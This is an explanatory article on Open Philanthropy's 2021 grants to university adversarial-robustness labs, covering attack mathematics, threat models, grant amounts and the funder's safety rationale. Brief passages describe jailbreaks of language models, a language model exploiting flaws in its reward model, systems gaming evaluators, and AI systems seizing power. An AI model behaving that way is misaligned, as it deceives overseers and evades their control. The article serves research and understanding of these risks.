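# Open Philanthropy's 2021 grants to university adversarial robustness laboratories

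## What is adversarial robustness, and who was the funder?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation whose concerns include risks from advanced AI, recommended twelve grants totalling about $5.4 million for university research on the subject. The researchers worked in the United States and Germany. Some led established groups, and others were just opening their first laboratory.

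Research on adversarial robustness studies adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a model err. An adversarial example is usually an ordinary photograph, altered so slightly that a person cannot see the difference. Early explanations attributed the errors to the complexity of deep neural networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that a far simpler model has the same weakness if its input contains enough numbers.

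### How tiny changes add up

Take a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the size of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection showing ten kinds of object. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the photograph amounts to 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a linear classifier has to tell cats from dogs. It multiplies each number x by a fixed weight w and adds up the products:

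s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂

A positive score s means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". In this example, every weight is +0.02 or −0.02, and a photograph of a cat has a score of +1.0.

An attacker who may alter each number by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, lowers the numbers that have a positive weight and raises those that have a negative one. Each alteration takes only 0.02 × 0.031 ≈ 0.0006 off the score. But all of them push the same way, and there are 3,072 of them:

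3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.93

The score drops from 1.0 to −0.93 and the classifier answers "dog". (The sum assumes that no pixel value runs into 0 or 1 on the way.)

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the score, because the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel. It typically shifts the score by 0.02 × 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 0.035, about 1/55 of the attacker's shift. In Goodfellow and colleagues' general formula, an attacker who can change each of n inputs by up to ε can shift the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though the limit on the change to each input stays the same.

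They tried this on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on attacked ones. The limit was 0.25, much looser than 8/255, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people could still read them. A neural network has no single list of weights to use for the attack, so the attacker computes the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error rises as each input value changes. Moving every value by ε in the direction that raises the error gives an attack in one step. With the same limit of 0.25, a neural network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images and assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. Training the network with random noise of that size left the error rate at 86% or 90%, depending on the kind of noise.

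The sum above shows why small changes can accumulate, but the linear account does not fully explain why they do so in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the account's central assumption, that a network behaves like a linear function near an image, and found it false. The original image and the attacked one lay on different linear pieces of the network's function, and the function bent more often along the attacker's direction than along a random one.

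### Threat models and robust accuracy

A claim that a model "resists attack" means little unless it specifies which attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore asks that every proposed defence come with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Three of the paper's authors, Wieland Brendel, Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Mądry, were later among the researchers whom the 2021 grants supported. An attacker's goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one. For example, a malware author wants a malicious program to pass as harmless but has no use for the reverse. Researchers normally assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows everything about the model. They take this assumption from cryptography, where a system that depends on the secrecy of its design is considered badly made.

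The figure 8/255 is a limit on the attacker's capabilities. A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may move each value up or down by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. In symbols, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where δ is the list of changes and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest one. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), a public ranking of defended image classifiers, uses this limit for CIFAR-10 and a tighter one of 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Both limits come from earlier work, which set them low enough that the correct label should stay the same.

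Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench list classifies 93.6% of ordinary images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The best model without any defence reaches 99.5% on ordinary images, so robustness comes with lower accuracy on those images. Robust accuracy figures are not comparable across threat models, and *Physical AI* (2026) gives the same warning about attack success rates.

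Few real attackers would limit themselves to eight steps of brightness. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change threat model is highly limited, but defend it because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) is more critical, noting that someone trying to get a picture past a copyright filter can simply rotate it, and that malware need not resemble any harmless program. The two positions are compatible because passing the small-change test is necessary for security but far from sufficient.

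The same terms apply to language models, where the attacker often seeks a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. The limit on changes is harder to state for text, which has no obvious counterpart to a step of pixel brightness. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes an attacker by computing effort as well as by knowledge and limits on the changes.

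### Attacks, empirical defences and certified defences

In this field, an attack is a procedure that searches for a successful change. If the search fails, a better one may still succeed, so robust accuracy measured by an attack is an upper bound on the true figure. RobustBench tries to lower this bound by running four different attacks in sequence, each on the images on which the earlier attacks failed.

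The only evidence for an empirical defence is that the model has withstood the attacks people tried. The best-known such defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs. Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that other researchers had quickly broken most published defences, and they blamed much of this on weak testing. Some defences, for instance, scramble the gradient, so attacks that follow it fail. The harmful inputs still exist, however, and an attacker who understands the defence can find them another way. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider a test nearly worthless unless the attacker knows the defence and has adapted the attack to it.

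A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a given limit can change the classifier's answer. In the simplest case, the linear classifier, an attacker limited to changes of 8/255 per value can't move the score by more than 1.93. Any photograph that scores above 1.93 is therefore safe from every attack within that limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The cat photograph scores only 1.0, so its guarantee is weaker. Its answer can't flip if each value changes by less than 0.0163 (slightly more than 4/255), which is 1.0 divided by 61.44, the sum of the weights' sizes.

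Calculating a neural network's robustness exactly is generally infeasible. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient method is known. Certification methods use cautious estimates, so they give a lower bound that is often well below the true value. If an attack defeats 40 of 100 correctly classified images and a certificate covers 35, the true number of robust images is between 35 and 60.

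### Failures without an attacker

Models can also fail when nobody is trying to fool them. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of stop signs, which a self-driving car may encounter tilted, half hidden, displayed on an LED panel or printed on a shirt. They treat this problem separately from adversarial robustness. Croce and colleagues test a model on corrupted images, such as blurred ones, by averaging its accuracy over many kinds and strengths of corruption. Robust accuracy is instead measured under the worst allowed change to each image. The worst change can have a much larger effect than a random one, as with the cat photograph, where random noise moved the score by 0.035 and an attacker moved it by 1.93.

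The two fields do share a motive. A system that fails once in a billion uses looks perfect in ordinary testing. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. A deliberate search for the worst case is more likely to find one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, as a possibility for research, that training for the worst case might also make systems sturdier in unusual conditions.

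Some of the 2021 grants cover both adversarial robustness and distribution shift. Open Philanthropy described its grant for Robin Jia at the University of Southern California as support for research on "adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution generalization". Out-of-distribution generalization is the usual term for good performance under distribution shift. A paper from such a grant may therefore fit the grant's purpose even if it doesn't involve an attacker.

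### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but Tuna and Moskovitz remained its main funders and sat on its boards. Good Ventures had no employees of its own and relied largely on Open Philanthropy's staff for research and advice.

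Open Philanthropy made the 2021 robustness grants under one of its focus areas, "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it wrote that misuse, accidents and harmful effects on society might each reach the scale of a global catastrophe, and it expressed interest in technical research that could make accidents less likely.

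Open Philanthropy renamed the focus area "Navigating Transformative AI" in October 2025 because some people had wrongly thought the organisation opposed AI development as such, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025). On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) tied the new name to its growing work for other donors, whose giving through the organisation passed $100 million in 2024 and more than doubled in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) adds that many outsiders had thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same thing, and that people also confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organisations.

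### What it means to recommend a grant

Open Philanthropy nearly always uses the verb "recommend" in its grant announcements. On its page for the MIT grant, it wrote that it had recommended a grant "to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to support research by Professor Aleksander Madry". The university is the legal recipient, and the professor directs the work. The page also lists two grant investigators, the staff members who examined the proposal.

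Open Philanthropy "recommended" grants because it usually did not hold the money itself. According to its *Governance* page, recommendations typically went to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and only in some cases to Good Ventures. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity from which the donor proposes payments and the charity has the final say. Good Ventures lists the MIT grant on its website, but this does not establish who paid, since Good Ventures says the site also includes the Silicon Valley fund's grants.

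In practice, the recommendation decided whether a grant was made. Under the current procedure, described in Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the investigator writes up the case for a grant, senior staff approve it, and an outside body then carries out legal checks. More than 99.5% of the grants that senior staff approved have received funding.

The grants mostly pay for the time of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in university machine learning groups, along with the computing their experiments need. The 2021 announcements give no budgets, but when Open Philanthropy renewed its support for Cihang Xie's laboratory at Santa Cruz in 2023, it specified that $114,000 would cover salaries and other costs for two graduate students. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* from 2025 mentions salaries, cloud computing, paid access to commercial models and start-up money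 for new academic laboratories.

Universities also take a share of research grants for buildings and administration. Coefficient Giving now caps that share at 10% of direct costs, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, so a grant of $110,000 leaves at least $100,000 for research. By default the funder requires no formal written reports, though its investigators usually ask for updates about every six months. Researchers may choose whether to name the funder in their papers. If this was also true in 2021, a paper that does not name Open Philanthropy may still have had its support.

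## Which grants were made in 2021, and how large were they?

The twelve grants totaled $5,374,413. Ten went to seven US universities, and two went to the University of Tübingen in Germany. The career stages in the table follow Open Philanthropy's wording, which distinguishes professors from "early-career" and "postdoctoral" researchers.

| Researcher | University | Month in 2021 | Amount | Term | Career stage | Grant investigators |
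|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | January | $265,000 | 3 years | Early career | Olsson, Beckstead |
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | February* | $1,430,000 | 3 years | Professor | Olsson, Dewey |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | February* | $330,000 | 3 years | Professor | Olsson, Dewey |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | February* | $330,000 | 3 years | Professor | Olsson, Dewey |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | February* | $300,000 | 3 years | Professor | Olsson, Dewey |
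| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | February* | $590,000 | 3 years | Early career | Olsson, Beckstead |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | May* | $330,000 | 3 years | Professor | Olsson |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | August | $320,000 | 3 years | Early career | — |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | August* | $330,792 | 3 years | Early career | Olsson |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | August* | $330,792 | 3 years | Early career | — |
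| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | August | $87,829 | Not stated | Postdoctoral | — |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | October | $730,000 | 3 years | Early career | — |

A dash means the investigator's name is not known. Months with an asterisk are supported only by an index of the funder's database. Official sources support the other four months. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* dates Xie's award to January, Good Ventures dates Schmidt's to October, and Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* dates Jia's to August. Open Philanthropy mentioned its "August 2021 support" for Raghunathan when it funded her again the following year.

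In an email of 15 July 2021, Open Philanthropy (2021) listed robustness research at MIT and Tübingen among the grants it had announced between April and June. This is consistent with the grants having been made in February and announced some months later, but it does not confirm the month.

Catherine Olsson investigated at least eight of the twelve grants, and those eight were worth $3.9 million, or 73% of the total. She investigated four of these with Daniel Dewey, all for professors, and two early-career grants with Nick Beckstead, for Brendel's research at Tübingen and Xie's at Santa Cruz. The investigators and university staff reviewed the public descriptions of these eight grants, but the investigators did not write them, so the few sentences on each page are not an investigator's own account of why a researcher was chosen.

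### How the money was divided

The funding looks more even when totaled by university than when listed by individual, because Berkeley, Stanford and Tübingen each received more than one grant.

| University | Grants | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 1 | $1,430,000 | 26.6% |
| Tübingen | 2 | $890,000 | 16.6% |
| UC Berkeley | 3 | $747,829 | 13.9% |
| Washington | 1 | $730,000 | 13.6% |
| Stanford | 2 | $661,584 | 12.3% |
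| Carnegie Mellon | 1 | $330,000 | 6.1% |
| Southern California | 1 | $320,000 | 6.0% |
| UC Santa Cruz | 1 | $265,000 | 4.9% |

The five professors received $2,720,000, about 51% of the total, and the seven early-career researchers, including Raghunathan, the postdoctoral researcher, received $2,654,413, about 49%. Mądry received more than half of the professors' money. The other four professors received an average of $322,500, less than the early-career average of about $379,000.

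Two large grants raise that early-career average. Open Philanthropy recommended $730,000 for Schmidt, more than twice what it recommended for Kolter, Wagner or Song. Brendel's $590,000 grant was nearly twice as large as Hein's at the same university. Grants to the other five early-career researchers averaged about $267,000.

The "early-career" researchers were at different stages. According to the University of Washington's *Ludwig Schmidt*, Schmidt finished a doctorate at MIT in 2018 and joined the university as an assistant professor after a postdoc at Berkeley. Brendel received a doctorate in 2014 and had led a research group on robust machine learning since 2020, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. A new laboratory has to hire its first students and buy computing time, which may explain some of the larger grants, though this reason does not appear in the announcements.

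### What a typical grant could pay for

Eight of the twelve grants were between $265,000 and $331,000. The median was $330,000, or $110,000 a year for three years. Open Philanthropy may have reached the annual figure by adding 10% for overheads to $100,000, but this is a guess.

The funder's support for doctoral students gives an idea of what $110,000 could buy. In April 2021 it also awarded PhD fellowships, and Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* puts their cost at about $1,300,000 for five students over five years. This works out at $52,000 per student per year:

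$1,300,000 ÷ (5 students × 5 years) = $52,000

At that price, a $330,000 grant would support about two doctoral students for its three years. Schmidt's grant, at $243,000 a year, would support between four and five, and Mądry's, at $477,000 a year, about nine. The real numbers were probably lower, because postdoctoral researchers cost more than students and the grants also had to cover computing and the university's share.

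For most of these groups, the money was enough to add a couple of people but not to pay for a whole laboratory, except perhaps a very small one. Raghunathan's $87,829 would have covered one postdoctoral researcher for perhaps a year.

### Amounts that changed later

The total of $5,374,413 uses the current grant amounts, at least one of which differs from the original. Open Philanthropy notes that it updated the amount of Raghunathan's grant in July 2023 but does not give the earlier figure or a reason, so the total it committed in 2021 may have been somewhat higher or lower.

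Similar revisions affected the PhD fellowships. Good Ventures lists $1,300,000 for five students, while Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* lists about $1,000,000 for four, although it still profiles five. It labels the total an estimate because tuition costs and exchange rates can change. The robustness grants carry no such caveat, and there is no sign that any of their amounts changed except Raghunathan's.

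### The grants beside the funder's other AI spending

The twelve robustness grants were a small part of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI. Larks, the pseudonymous author of a yearly review of AI safety research and charities, estimated that spending at $68.5 million in the 2021 edition, most of it in two grants. The robustness grants equal about 8% of that total, but the comparison is rough because Larks's estimate and the list above cover different periods. Larks did not discuss the robustness grants in the section on Open Philanthropy.

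Awards from January 2021 show the same difference in scale. Xie's laboratory received $265,000 that month, while Good Ventures lists $11,955,246 for the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a research centre at Berkeley, and $8,000,000 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies technology policy. Each of these two larger awards exceeded the total of all twelve robustness grants.

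### Which 2021 grants are not on the list?

The list covers grants that Open Philanthropy awarded to universities in 2021 for a named researcher's work on robustness. The wording of the announcements makes these criteria fairly easy to apply. Open Philanthropy described Kolter's grant as supporting research "on adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety", and used the same phrase for most of the others. Brendel's announcement uses only the word "robustness", and Jia's also includes performance under distribution shift.

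The most consequential omission is a grant for Percy Liang at Stanford. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,500,000 over three years for Liang's research "on AI safety and alignment", according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*, which reproduces the funder's description. The funder hoped to speed up progress on technical problems and bring younger researchers into alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Some of the money may have gone to robustness work, but the stated purpose is much broader. Including the grant would raise the total by 28%, to $6,874,413, and make Stanford the largest recipient, ahead of MIT.

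This section also excludes a grant to the University of Cambridge because it was labeled as machine learning research in general. It excludes the $425,800 that Good Ventures lists in October 2021 for the Language Model Safety Fund because the fund's subject was misalignment in language models.

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning comes closer to qualifying. Its researchers planned to classify known attacks on machine learning and analyse the risks in how such systems are built, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berryville Institute of Machine Learning — Machine Learning Security Research*. This work overlaps with adversarial robustness, but the institute is not a university laboratory, so its grant would not be included even if it dates from 2021.

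Through the PhD fellowships, Open Philanthropy supported individual students, chosen from 397 applicants, and gave them "a broad mandate" to decide which research would be most valuable. The fellows' interests included interpreting language models, the incentives that automated decisions create, and inferring human goals from behaviour.

### How to link a paper to a grant

The best evidence that a grant supported a paper is an acknowledgement thanking Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures for funding, but it may not identify the grant. All five students profiled as 2021 fellows were at Berkeley, Stanford or MIT, or about to start there, and these universities also held robustness grants. If a fellow co-wrote a paper with a robustness grantee, a line thanking Open Philanthropy could refer to either award. Later grants cause the same difficulty. Xie, for instance, had a first grant from January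 2021 and then a second for the same line of research.

A robustness paper that doesn't acknowledge a grant can still be linked to it, though more weakly, if the researcher's group published the paper during the grant's term. If the three-year terms began with the awards, they ended between January and October 2024. But a paper from the spring of 2021 probably reports research that began before the money arrived, and work from the last months of a grant may have been published only after the grant ended.

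Timing is weak evidence mainly because the researchers had other funders. The German Research Foundation (DFG), a public body, funded a project by Hein on almost the same subject. DFG's *Towards everywhere reliable classification* describes a plan to combine adversarial robustness with the detection of inputs unlike anything in the training data. The University of Tübingen's *Auf dem Weg zu einer überall verlässlichen Klassifizierung* lists the project as running from 16 June 2021 to 15 June 2024, so it overlapped with nearly all of Hein's Open Philanthropy grant. A robustness paper that Hein's group published in 2022 could have used money from either funder or both.

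Similarly, Mądry began leading a project in January 2021 on the robustness of models in real-world conditions, as part of a collaboration between MIT and Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency.

The university named on a paper is not a reliable guide either, because some researchers moved. Brendel joined the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in May 2022, little more than a year into a grant whose legal recipient was the University of Tübingen. Raghunathan had moved from Berkeley to Carnegie Mellon by the second grant. Schmidt's first papers at Washington may include work begun at Berkeley.

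Neither kind of link shows that the research depended on the grant. Hein might have done the same work with the DFG's money alone. A researcher with several funders can also use a grant to pay for a project that would have gone ahead anyway, then spend the money this frees on another project, which is the grant's real effect. New laboratories with few funders may have depended more on the money. Measuring a grant's effect would require knowing what comparable researchers did without one.

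## Why did Open Philanthropy fund this research, and did it continue?

Open Philanthropy said it made the 2021 grants "as a means to improve AI safety". It did not explain how more robust models would make AI safer, and it set no milestones and made no forecast.

Open Philanthropy stated the same purpose for its grants to Jia and Brendel as for the others, so the broader subjects it named for those two grants probably reflect what the researchers wanted to study.

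Anything more about Open Philanthropy's reasoning has to be inferred from what it wrote about other grants and from the backgrounds of the people who investigated the 2021 grants.

### Reasons given for other grants

Open Philanthropy gave a fuller explanation for an earlier gift of $100,000 to Stanford University, which supported machine learning security research by Professor Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr, then his doctoral student. Daniel Dewey investigated this gift and was later an investigator of four of the 2021 grants. Open Philanthropy wrote that such research probes the worst-case performance of models and was a promising way to ensure that they are "doing the right thing" in a way that generalizes.

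Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for the gift. It considered Tramèr a very strong student who was doing excellent work, and it expected excellent security research to be very important for AI safety. It also expected more money for relevant areas to move the whole field in a good direction, and called the gift "a small nudge" in that direction.

Of these three reasons, one is about a person, one is about a field, and only one is about the value of the research itself, which Open Philanthropy expected but did not argue for. The 2021 grants look similar, since each names a researcher rather than a project. By then, the funding had grown more than fiftyfold.

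Open Philanthropy also made a much smaller payment that shows an early interest in attacks beyond the standard ones. It reimbursed Daniel Kang, Jacob Steinhardt, Yi Sun and Alex Zhai for $2,351 of technology costs in a study of robustness to "unforeseen adversaries", attackers whose methods the defender did not anticipate. It believed the study would speed up progress on worst-case robustness.

Open Philanthropy gave its fullest explanation in a list of research topics for applicants to the PhD fellowship. The surviving version dates from 2021 or later, because it mentions Anthropic, an AI company founded that year. To choose topics, Open Philanthropy imagined that developers would build very powerful systems with the general methods then in use, asked how those systems might fail to do what their designers intended, and looked for research that could prevent such failures. Its technical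 advisers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford, along with other researchers, suggested many of the examples in the list.

Many of the topics fell under reward learning, interpretability or reliability. Reliability covered both subjects of Jia's grant, adversarial inputs and distribution shift. Open Philanthropy warned that a system might perform "arbitrarily poorly" under either, and that the harm could be especially great if the failure caused another system to learn the wrong objective.

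### Catherine Olsson's background

Catherine Olsson investigated most of the grants. Olsson joined Open Philanthropy in January 2019 after working as a research engineer at Google Brain and OpenAI (Levine 2019, *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research*).

A few months earlier, Olsson had co-written *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) with Tom Brown, Nicholas Carlini and others. They proposed a contest that dropped the usual limit on how much an attacker can change an image. A defender submits a model that distinguishes birds from bicycles and may decline to answer when its confidence is low. An attacker may then submit any image, provided people agree on what it shows. The model must not make a single confident mistake.

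Olsson's stated worries as a grantmaker were about something far larger than image classifiers. The school magazine profile *Catherine Olsson ’08* (Collins, 2020) described the future that concerned Olsson, in which companies use AI systems as virtual staff and put them in charge of important processes. Such a system might commit fully to a seriously mistaken course of action, and people might be unable to stop the consequences from spreading.

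Olsson therefore understood before making any of these grants that small-change tests were narrow. The investigators probably saw those tests as a starting point and expected good researchers to move beyond them, though nothing on the grant pages confirms this.

### Has a model that fails under attack learned the wrong thing?

Together, these statements suggest an argument with three premises, although Open Philanthropy never set it out in this form. The premises are that a model that fails on worst-case inputs has not learned what its designers intended, that advanced systems will encounter such inputs, and that methods academics develop on today's models will carry over to those systems.

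The classifier in the earlier example labels a photograph of a cat "dog" after a change that people can't see. It must be using a rule that agrees with human judgement on ordinary photographs but not on some others, so tests that use only ordinary photographs would miss the difference.

The worry about advanced systems is similar. An AI system might learn to produce work that looks good to its evaluators when its designers wanted work that is good, and the two goals could look the same during training. Beckstead and Bergal, writing for Open Philanthropy in 2021, called one version of this "competent misgeneralization," in which the system keeps its abilities outside its training conditions but pursues an objective that nobody wanted.

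The analogy is weak where it relies on the word "competent", because a classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog is not pursuing anything. Open Philanthropy later emphasized this distinction in its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for researchers seeking grants. It asked for inputs that make a system work skilfully towards a forbidden goal, rather than inputs that merely cause a misunderstanding or a mistake, since it expected mistakes to disappear as models became more capable. By that standard, much of the research on image classifiers studied a problem that general progress would solve.

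Some evidence suggests that general progress isn't enough, because a system can be very skilled on average and still have a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to exploit KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into blunders, without playing Go especially well. But those blunders were still mistakes, so the result does not show that a system vulnerable to attack also has the wrong goals.

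### Will advanced systems meet worst-case inputs?

A widely used AI system will attract many people who want to misuse it, and they will look for inputs that make it fail. But they have little reason to focus on the kinds of inputs that most academic researchers were studying.

Justin Gilmer, Ryan Adams, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues made this objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), arguing that papers on defences had mostly studied toy games unconnected to any specific security concern. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for instance, can cover the sign or knock it over instead of making a change that people cannot see, and a defence against invisible changes would not prevent this. Goodfellow's involvement gave the paper weight because he had helped to start the line of research he and his colleagues were criticising.

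The objection is more damaging for Open Philanthropy's purpose than for ordinary computer security. A spammer at least resembles the attacker assumed in academic research, since both choose inputs to get past a classifier. But Olsson's virtual employee might commit to a disastrous plan without any attacker being involved.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly accepted the criticism in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which appeared in September 2021, after Open Philanthropy had made most of the grants. They recommended studying attacks that people can notice and attacks that defenders did not foresee. They also argued that robustness matters even when nobody is attacking, because AI systems increasingly learn from other models, and a system in training may exploit the errors of the model that judges it.

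FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, developed this reply in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. Training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. If some bad answers score highly, training tends to find them, much as an attacker would, even if the language model has no hostile intent.

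A small calculation shows how selection magnifies errors. Suppose that each answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and that quality and error vary independently, both with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on a bell curve. A randomly chosen answer has an average error of zero. But if training picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, the expected score of the winner is

3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6

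where 3.24 is the expected maximum of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve. On average, half of the winner's score, about 2.3, is error. The other half is real quality, so the search is still worthwhile here. It stops being worthwhile if a few bad answers have enormous errors, because a strong enough search will then choose those answers for their errors alone. Adversarial examples are errors of exactly this kind. Developers reduce the danger by limiting how far training can move the language model from its starting point.

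This argument is a better reason to connect robustness with AI safety than the threat of altered photographs. Open Philanthropy partly anticipated it in the fellowship list, where it warned about failures that lead a system to learn the wrong objective. However, the argument supports research on making reward models robust much more than it supports raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 against pixel changes of up to 8/255.

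### Do the methods carry over?

Adversarial training was the leading defence for image classifiers in 2021, but it has since worked poorly on language models. Open Philanthropy called it a natural approach in the 2025 guide, but wrote that it "generalizes poorly and degrades general capabilities" when used on these models. Training a model on known jailbreaks may not stop new kinds, and it may make the model worse at ordinary tasks, as adversarial training does with image classifiers.

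Some of the mathematics has lasted better. In adversarial training for images, the developer looks for model settings θ that keep the error L low even after the worst allowed change δ to an image x with correct label y:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Researchers cannot add a small number to a word, but a language model converts words into lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes them. In latent adversarial training, the developer applies the worst-case change to these activations, without having to find a text that triggers the bad behaviour. If h is the list of activations that a text produces partway through the model, the attacked version is h + δ, again with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

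Gilmer and colleagues' objection also applies here. Open Philanthropy pointed out in the 2025 guide that current versions search only near activations the developer has already seen, while inputs that cause rare and terrible behaviour may produce activations far from those. It suggested replacing the simple distance limit with one that follows the patterns of real activations.

The field's testing standards have carried over to language models more easily than its defences. In its 2025 guide, Open Philanthropy required researchers to assume the attacker has full access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, when they study hidden triggers in language models or test methods for removing knowledge from them. Robustness researchers had long made the same assumption, known as white-box access, in their work on images.

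The value of the grants did not depend entirely on whether any of these methods lasted. If the main aim was to draw capable researchers towards safety, as the Stanford gift suggests, the grants could succeed even though the early benchmarks were poor stand-ins for the failures Open Philanthropy feared. By that standard, though, the grants succeeded only if the researchers later applied their skills to more relevant problems.

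### The October 2021 call for proposals

In the same month as Schmidt's grant, Open Philanthropy invited researchers to propose AI alignment projects that used deep learning. The new priorities it announced did not include adversarial robustness. The index page *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021) dates the call to 28 October. Nick Beckstead, who had investigated the grants for Brendel and Xie, wrote the call with Asya Bergal.

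The call had four research directions:

- measuring and forecasting risks, such as abilities that appear unexpectedly as models improve
- improving human feedback on tasks that people find hard to judge
- interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally
- truthful and honest AI

Robustness was close to the concerns behind the call. Two of the four failures that Beckstead and Bergal described involve a system that behaves well in training but stops doing so in use. But they proposed to look for such failures by examining the model's internals rather than by searching for inputs that make it fail.

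Beckstead and Bergal also asked more of applicants. They required each proposal to explain how success would help avoid the failures they had described or otherwise lower the chance that AI systems would seize power, and they promised to examine that explanation critically. Grants would normally be limited to $1 million and two years, with a three-page progress report every six months. No comparable explanation accompanies any of the robustness grants.

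The contrast suggests that by late 2021 Open Philanthropy's staff could describe more direct ways to pursue their goals. But the omission does not prove that Open Philanthropy had lost interest in robustness. The call covered only some of its spending, and the organization may have seen less need to advertise for research it was already funding.

### When the investigators left

All three investigators of the 2021 grants left that year, according to Ajeya Cotra's *New roles on my team* (2023). Dewey left first, and by May 2021 Open Philanthropy was supporting him as an outside grantee. It described the $175,000 grant as money for writing that would help junior researchers contribute to alignment. Open Philanthropy's *Daniel Dewey — AI Alignment Projects (2022)* (2022) records a second grant of the same size.

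Olsson moved to Anthropic and was first author of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a study of how language models pick up patterns from their input. Beckstead became chief executive of the Future Fund, a charity funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and later co-founded the Secure AI Project, which works on AI policy.

For a time after they left, no single person ran the technical programme. Cotra writes that Holden Karnofsky handled the larger grants and Bergal the smaller ones, until both moved to other work. Cotra began making grants in October 2022, just before FTX collapsed, and spent the first few months helping researchers who had lost funding the Future Fund had promised them. A more normal programme resumed in late January 2023.

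Open Philanthropy named no investigator for some of its grants from late 2021, such as Jia's and Raghunathan's. The departures may explain this, or Open Philanthropy may have changed the format of its announcements, since the later robustness announcements also omit investigators' names.

### Later robustness grants

Open Philanthropy continued to fund robustness research after the investigators left, but on a smaller scale. It gave two of the 2021 grantees additional money for the subject and made grants to at least three other researchers.

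| Researcher | University | Date | Amount | Term | Stated subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan (second grant) | Carnegie Mellon | 2022 | $343,235 | 3 years | Adversarial examples |
| Chaowei Xiao | Arizona State | August 2022 | $200,000 | 3 years | Adversarial robustness |
| Cihang Xie (second grant) | UC Santa Cruz | January 2023 | $114,000 | Not stated | Adversarial robustness |
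| Matthias Bethge | Tübingen | 2023 | $575,000 | Not stated | Adversarial robustness |
| Xiangyu Zhang | Purdue | Not stated | $170,000 | Not stated | Robustness of language models |

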